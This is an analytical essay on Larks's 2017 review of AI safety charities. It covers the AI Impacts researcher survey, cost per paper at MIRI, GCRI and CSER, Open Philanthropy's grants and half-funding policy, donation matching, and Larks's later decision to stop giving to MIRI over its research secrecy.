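The main work Larks cited for AI Impacts was a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would be no more likely to answer. Respondents differed little from non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country of origin.

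The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America, a gap Larks singled out. Better information probably doesn't explain the gap, since many of the Asian respondents worked outside Asia, and neither seniority nor citations predicted respondents' answers. The two groups' estimates for truck driving were nearly the same, at 10.2 and 10.6 years.

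Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Logically this is much the same question, but the date for a 50% chance moved from 45 years away to 122. Larks thought the survey could be used to supply dates for decisions that depend on how much time is left, and to show that concern about AI risk is respectable and mainstream. A date that moves by 77 years with the wording is a poor basis for decisions, but the shift is less of a problem for the second use.

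The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction and a 20% chance to an extremely good one. Nearly half (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and 12% wanted less. Larks took this to mean that most researchers found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could usefully do much about it soon. It is comfortable to hold both views if the danger is 45 years away, as forecast, but much less so if it comes sooner.

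The forecast barely moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, put the 50% date at 2060, and so did a survey in 2022. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out, the date jumped to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That was almost exactly the date Asian respondents had given in 2016.

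Opinion on the risk was steadier. Grace and others published the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). On one version of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event on AI risk evidently differ from researchers who publish at conferences, which is a good reason to survey the researchers directly, as AI Impacts did.

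Progress has been faster than most of these forecasts predicted, at least for intellectual work. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them in 2022. The Europeans gave the earliest forecast for automating the job of AI researcher, at 80 years, while the North Americans predicted 124. Within ten years of the survey, language models were writing code for AI researchers and helping to run their experiments.

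Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a survey from that year in which a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems. Another quarter put the chance at 30%.

The 2016 respondents expected AI to match human truck drivers by 2027. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but people still drive nearly all trucks. The forecast for trucks may therefore prove slightly early, while the date for AI matching AI researchers looks decades too late. The same people gave both forecasts, and averaging their answers did not correct the second.

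### CSER's late start

The former CSER employee who answered Larks's complaint about missing research had worked there part-time, raising money, planning research and organising lectures, while also working for FHI. CSER's first researcher arrived in autumn 2015 and, when Larks made the complaint, had been there for about a year and was new to existential risk. By the end of 2017 two researchers had been there for more than two years, and their papers were starting to pass peer review.

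A part-time administrator costs little, so donors had not spent years funding papers that never appeared, which answers most of the complaint. In the 2018 edition, Larks acknowledged that timing might have been the problem and noted that CSER had published more that year than before.

The CSER papers that Larks found in 2017 were about the foundations of decision theory. In *Heart of DARCness*, Yang Liu and Huw Price argued that while people are deciding what to do, they have no degree of confidence about what they will do. Larks objected that there must be some odds at which a person would switch sides in a forced bet. But a bet on your own decision gives you a reason to change it. If someone offers you good odds that you'll stay at home, you can take the bet and stay at home, so the odds measure what it costs to influence you rather than how confident you were. Larks also doubted that the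 paper had much to do with AI safety, but changed position in the 2018 edition after connecting it with MIRI's work on agents that reason about themselves.

CSER also presented to the House of Lords, held workshops and had several native Mandarin speakers who could talk to researchers in China. Larks gave little credit for work that outsiders couldn't judge, and was pessimistic about a publicity project that the review did not name because it might still be secret. The project turned out to be a modification of the computer game Civilization V that let players research superintelligence. In the 2018 edition, Larks reported that the project had attracted some media attention, which "seemed less bad than I expected".

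### What a paper cost

These budgets are from the review. CSER's is in pounds. The LessWrong copy gives it in dollars, but Larks's later figure of about $1 million shows that the dollar sign is a mistake.

| Organisation | Annual budget | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about $1.9 million | AI safety only |
| CSER | about £750,000 (roughly $1 million) | several risks, with a bit less than half for AI |
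| GCRI | about $117,000 | several risks |
| AI Impacts | about $60,000 | AI strategy and timelines |

Larks found GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". The review names six GCRI pieces from 2017 and six MIRI papers but doesn't divide budgets by papers. Doing so gives about $20,000 per GCRI piece and $317,000 per MIRI paper, which makes GCRI about 16 times as productive by that measure.

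Cost per paper is a bad measure, mostly because it treats all papers as equal. Three of GCRI's six pieces were about catastrophic risks in general. Two of those were introductions to the subject, and the third developed a method for comparing ways to reduce risks but applied it to only a few interventions against nuclear war and comets. MIRI's total could be adjusted in either direction. Excluding the three papers that mostly re-explained older ideas doubles its cost per paper to $633,000. Keeping them and adding the three forum posts that MIRI particularly recommended to Larks lowers it to $211,000, though a single result as good as *Logical Induction* would matter more than any of these adjustments.

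The budgets are also hard to match to a year's output. GCRI spent less in 2017 than in 2016 because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had apparently ended, and some of the earlier money may have paid for work that came out in 2017. AI Impacts had one of the year's most discussed papers, the researcher survey, on a budget of only $60,000, but three of the paper's five authors, including Grace, had posts at FHI, and two had posts at Yale. Dividing CSER's output by its budget hardly makes sense, since two of the three CSER papers that Larks discussed don't mention CSER.

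Adam Gleave won the 2017 donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018) explained his grants, including those to GCRI and AI Impacts. According to the 2018 edition, he was impressed by GCRI's work on nuclear war but advised the group to aim for quality over quantity. Larks thought this advice plausible, and GCRI said it had made changes. A group that takes such advice will look worse on papers per dollar, at least for a while.

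Gleave also liked AI Impacts' work but doubted that the group could grow. Larks had the same doubt about small groups in general. AI Impacts planned to increase its budget from about $90,000 in 2018 to $360,000 in 2019, and GCRI wanted to increase its budget from about $140,000 to $500,000 a year.

All three groups survived their tight finances of 2017. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2022 and 2023, and Baum was still publishing at GCRI in 2024. CSER, which in 2017 needed new funding to continue beyond 2019, is still a research centre at Cambridge, while the much better-funded FHI has closed.

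## Open Philanthropy's grants, the gaps they left and the donation decision

While GCRI got by on about $117,000 a year, OpenAI had a single grant worth $10 million a year. The grant came from Open Philanthropy, whose choices largely determined where a smaller donor's money could still make a difference. By the time Larks wrote the review, its main grants to the groups discussed so far were these:

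| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | general support |
| CHAI | 2016 | part of a total of over $5 million | start-up money, alongside other funders |
| FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | mostly reserves, plus new junior staff |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | three years, with a board seat |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million | three years of general support |

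Open Philanthropy (2017) described the OpenAI grant as the start of a partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI reportedly had $1 billion in pledges already, and Hoffman thought its real gain was the endorsement. Larks noted the board seat without comment.

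The FHI grant was worth more than a year and a half of the institute's spending, but most of it was meant for reserves rather than research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI planned to use £1 million to raise its reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, so that it could offer people jobs without waiting for the next academic grant. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought that giving more might add much less than FHI's record suggested, because much of its best work came from Nick Bostrom, whose research already had funding.

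### Why MIRI's grant grew

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a fairly small grant because it doubted MIRI's approach, found the technical quality of the research hard to judge, and worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. A year later it committed more than seven times as much.

The main reason for the large grant to MIRI was one reviewer's opinion of *Logical Induction*. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Nobody with comparable credentials had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work before. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

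After hearing from its technical advisers, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, that MIRI's research was valuable. But it now found it more credible that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Suppose a funder thinks a research programme has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $10 million. If a good reviewer persuades the funder that the chance is 3%, the expected value rises to $30 million, even though the funder still thinks the programme will probably fail. This is a reasonable way to fund research, but it depends heavily on small probabilities that nobody can check.

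Larks suggested that donors who trust Open Philanthropy's process could treat the grant as a sign of MIRI's quality. Donors who do this risk counting the same evidence twice, because the grant reflects an expert's admiration for a paper that Larks had already praised the year before. The expert's opinion is useful to know, but it is weak evidence about MIRI's work in 2017.

### The half that Open Philanthropy left

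MIRI (2017) expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, if it managed to hire about ten new research staff. The new grant paid $1.25 million a year:

| Year | Planned budget | Share from the grant | Left to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | 45% | $1.55 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | 36% | $2.25 million |

Open Philanthropy had meant to pay about half of what MIRI could usefully spend each year. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of that amount, and MIRI's hiring plan exceeded the estimate. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more if MIRI found good uses for the money and raised enough elsewhere. Paying half of the planned spending would have taken another $150,000 in 2018 and $500,000 in 2019.

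The amounts left to raise overstate MIRI's need, because it also had savings. MIRI expected its savings and the next instalment of the grant to cover about nine months of spending at the start of 2019, but it wanted enough for eighteen. The extra nine months would cost about $2.6 million at the 2019 rate, and MIRI assumed that a third of its donations before then would arrive during the December fundraiser. The fundraiser would therefore have to bring in roughly $875,000, close to MIRI's middle target of $850,000. In the 2018 edition, Larks argued that a year of reserves should be plenty. By that standard, MIRI needed to raise only about $290,000 in the fundraiser.

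MIRI itself suggested that this might be a better year than usual for its long-time supporters to consider other projects, though it didn't know of any it thought would use the money better.

Open Philanthropy stopped at about half because an organisation with several funders can stay independent of each of them and is less likely to collapse if one leaves. The policy seems to have been fairly new. In December 2015, Open Philanthropy wrote that it often filled a whole funding gap with a single grant, which left little for individual donors to do.

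MIRI also reported that the larger grant was conditional on its raising the other half. This made it look as if Open Philanthropy would match a gift to MIRI dollar for dollar, but Larks saw "clearly game-theoretic problems here". Larks doesn't explain them, but the likely difficulty is that donors can't tell whether Open Philanthropy would only match their gifts or would cover any shortfall, and each side has a reason to wait for the other to pay. Suppose MIRI can use $2.5 million and individual donors have given $1 million. If Open Philanthropy will only match them, another $100,000 from individuals brings in $100,000 more from Open Philanthropy. If it would cover any shortfall, MIRI gets $2.5 million either way, and the new gift only saves Open Philanthropy $100,000.

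The match also ended once individuals had supplied their $1.25 million. After that, further gifts would bring in nothing extra unless Open Philanthropy decided to increase its grant. In a later interview, Karnofsky said the policy had always come from nervousness about providing too much of a group's money. He thought donors got some multiplier from it, but not one-to-one.

The grant might lower the value of the next dollar in another way. If MIRI would spend its first $2 million on its best projects and the next million on weaker ones, a large grant would leave other donors funding more of the weaker ones. Larks raised this possibility but didn't say how likely it was.

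By the 2018 edition, Larks thought the policy was bad because at best it made charities spend money on fundraising and outside donors spend time on research, and at worst it left valuable projects unfunded. Larks found this ironic, since Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had criticised donation matching in 2011.

### Depending on one person

Beckstead investigated the grants to MIRI and FHI. He also managed the Long-Term Future Fund, where small donors could pool their money and let him choose the recipients. Larks thought Beckstead was probably the field's most important funder and probably better informed than Larks was, but that the field's health should not depend on one person, "even if that person is awesome".

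This worry conflicts with Larks's later criticism of the half-budget policy. If Open Philanthropy had filled every gap, charities would have spent less on fundraising but depended more on Beckstead's judgement. The policy reduces that dependence only if the other half comes from donors who make their own decisions. Donors who gave through the Long-Term Future Fund would have been leaving the decision to Beckstead as well.

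By December 2017 the fund had made one fairly small grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money. After criticism on the Forum in 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the fund, brought in new managers and promised regular grants. Larks doubted that this would fix the underlying problem, reasoning that Beckstead must already have come across plenty of possible grants and would have made them if the fund really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy.

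### Where Larks gave

Larks planned significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, but gave no amounts. Larks printed the decision in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so readers could reach their own conclusions before decoding it.

GCRI is an obvious choice on output per dollar, and it also had few other sources of funding. The commenter who had been CSER's first employee urged readers to support it, arguing that GCRI was badly placed to win large grants and had never had enough money to show what it could do. This appeal is more convincing because the commenter had ties to two organisations that competed with GCRI for donations.

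The gift to MIRI is harder to explain from the review, since Larks gave MIRI little credit for its work in 2017. The case for the gift rested mainly on MIRI being hard to replace. Larks had also supported MIRI for years, and in the 2018 edition attributed those gifts to MIRI's "highly non-replaceable and groundbreaking work". The gift therefore probably reflected MIRI's work over a longer period than the twelve months under review.

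Larks didn't explain why AI Impacts got so much less than GCRI, but AI Impacts' small size may be the reason. A gift of $10,000 would have been about 17% of its budget, compared with 9% of GCRI's and 0.5% of MIRI's. AI Impacts planned to use new money to hire more part-time researchers, and Larks was wary of how small groups grow.

CHAI got nothing because it had enough money and wasn't looking for more, although Larks could imagine funding it later. The reasons given here for omitting FHI and CSER are partly inference. Larks had given to FHI the year before, so he probably left it out this time because it asked him to. He probably left out CSER because he had found only a few papers from it, despite a budget several times GCRI's, and because it had grants until 2019. The 2018 edition supports this explanation, since Larks compares CSER and GCRI directly there and prefers GCRI for doing possibly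 as much work with far less money.

### Matched gifts and a reader's objection

In December 2017, three professional poker players offered to match donations to MIRI and to nine organisations that did not work on AI safety. Larks thought it somewhat plausible that the players would not otherwise have given the money. A reader on LessWrong argued that Larks should therefore give only to MIRI this time and only to GCRI the next time, instead of splitting the donation between them.

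Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give each year, and the sponsors match gifts to MIRI only in the first year. If the donor splits the money equally in both years, each charity gets $10,000 from the donor, and the sponsors give MIRI $5,000. Under the reader's plan, each charity still gets $10,000 from the donor, but the sponsors give MIRI $10,000, which is $5,000 more at no extra cost to the donor.

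This works only if the sponsors still have matching money that nobody else will claim. They had set a limit of $300,000 for MIRI, and MIRI (2018) later reported that donors reached it within two weeks. They had reached it by 27 December at the latest, a week after Larks published the review. An additional early donor would have used matching money that another donor would otherwise have used, so MIRI would have received $300,000 from the sponsors either way.

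The plan also assumes that GCRI, which was short of money, could wait a year and that the situation would be different by then. But another matching scheme included MIRI in 2018, so by the same argument the donor should have put GCRI off again. The reader was right that splitting can waste a match but didn't show that Larks's split did so, and Larks didn't reply to the objection.

In the 2018 edition, Larks called matching schemes tied to a single charity somewhat dishonest, but admitted having paid for at least one. Larks had no such complaint about schemes that match gifts to any charity the donor chooses, and recommended using them as much as possible.

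### How readers received the review

One LessWrong reader offered to pay Larks for the work, and another listed the use of rot13 to encode the donation decision among the reasons for promoting the post on the site. EA Newsletter (2018), which went to about 50,000 subscribers on 9 January, recommended the review as doing "a great job at filling the gaps". Giving Compass, a website for donors, reprinted part of Larks's conclusion but stopped just before the encoded decision.

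The EA Newsletter added that "the 2017 version" had been the most upvoted post in the Forum's history. This probably refers to the 2016 edition, since Larks's bibliography lists that edition with 2017 in its title, and a commenter on the new review had noted that the previous year's was tied for the most upvotes. The reviews became a regular series, and *Timeline of AI safety* includes the start of the series in its events for 2016, along with the launch of CHAI.

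It's much less clear whether the review affected any donations. One reader wrote that posts like this, published when people make their yearly gifts, influenced their giving more than a year-round blog would. Another had already given to MIRI and wanted both MIRI and GCRI to get more money. Nobody seems to have counted the donations that followed.

### What MIRI did with the money

The gap that Larks had tried to help fill soon closed. MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, about twice its most ambitious target of $1.25 million. Two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency, whose price had risen sharply that year. The largest gift, worth $763,970, was from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The 75 people who gave between $500 and $5,000 supplied less than 5% of the total. The fundraiser and the next instalment from Open Philanthropy together covered MIRI's planned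 2018 budget with almost $1 million left over.

MIRI then spent more than it had planned. By late 2018, MIRI (2018) expected to spend $3.5 million that year, the amount it had forecast for 2019. It spent the extra money on workshops for computer scientists, a larger internship programme, some pay rises and a search for better offices. Spending had risen by two-thirds in a year, but MIRI had so far added only two of the ten research staff it wanted.

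MIRI thought the year had gone well and that it could turn unexpected money into valuable work. The workshops had produced one full-time hire and about ten promising candidates, and hiring takes time. Still, this is roughly the pattern falling returns would produce. Donors couldn't judge the research itself, because in November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

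### The break with MIRI

Larks found the new policy "very awkward to deal with". Secrecy may be justified, but an organisation may also have nothing to show because its work failed or because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets.

Larks considered a few ways for a donor to fund secret research safely. Donors could trust researchers of very strict moral character without seeing their work, but Larks didn't think MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. Employees might also leak news of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. The most practical suggestion was for large donors to read the research in confidence and vouch for it to smaller ones. Larks wasn't aware of any such arrangement at MIRI.

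Open Philanthropy would have been the natural donor for that role. In 2019 it recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, and in 2020 it recommended $7,703,750. These grants should reassure small donors only if Open Philanthropy's staff had seen the secret work or had other good evidence about it.

Larks gave MIRI nothing in 2018. The decision, again in rot13, explains that Larks could not "in good faith" donate without disclosure, and adds that MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves. Larks gave to CHAI for the first time, impressed by the quality and volume of its work, and again to GCRI, the only organisation that Larks chose in all three years:

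| Edition | Main gifts | Smaller gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI | GCRI |
| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI | AI Impacts |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI | none named |

Reserves can't have mattered much to the decision. MIRI had enough to cover about a year and a half of spending, while Larks estimated that CHAI had enough for about two years, including grants promised but not yet paid, so reserves alone would have favored MIRI. CHAI's advantage was that Larks could read its papers.

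Larks had practical reasons for passing over several other organisations. FHI and its Oxford neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, needed the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring anyone, which made research there more expensive to fund. AI Impacts had enough money to test its expansion, and Larks thought its plan to hire new people was riskier than GCRI's plan to make its part-time staff full-time. Larks was torn about Ought, a San Francisco group that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones, but judged its need slightly less pressing. OpenAI and DeepMind had done good work but were too well funded for a small donor to make a difference.

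Most other MIRI donors don't seem to have followed Larks. MIRI's next fundraiser raised only $946,981, but it had 345 donors, almost as many as the year before. The 2017 fundraiser had raised about $850,000 excluding cryptocurrency, so the fall was probably due more to the crash in cryptocurrency prices than to secrecy. The totals don't show whether the same people gave in both years.

At the end of the 2018 decision, Larks announced a plan to pay individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application process. Larks had previously preferred to fund organisations because donors could hold them accountable, but the plan suited Larks's habit of judging only finished work. Unlike a donation, which funds future work, a reward can be based entirely on the past year's papers.
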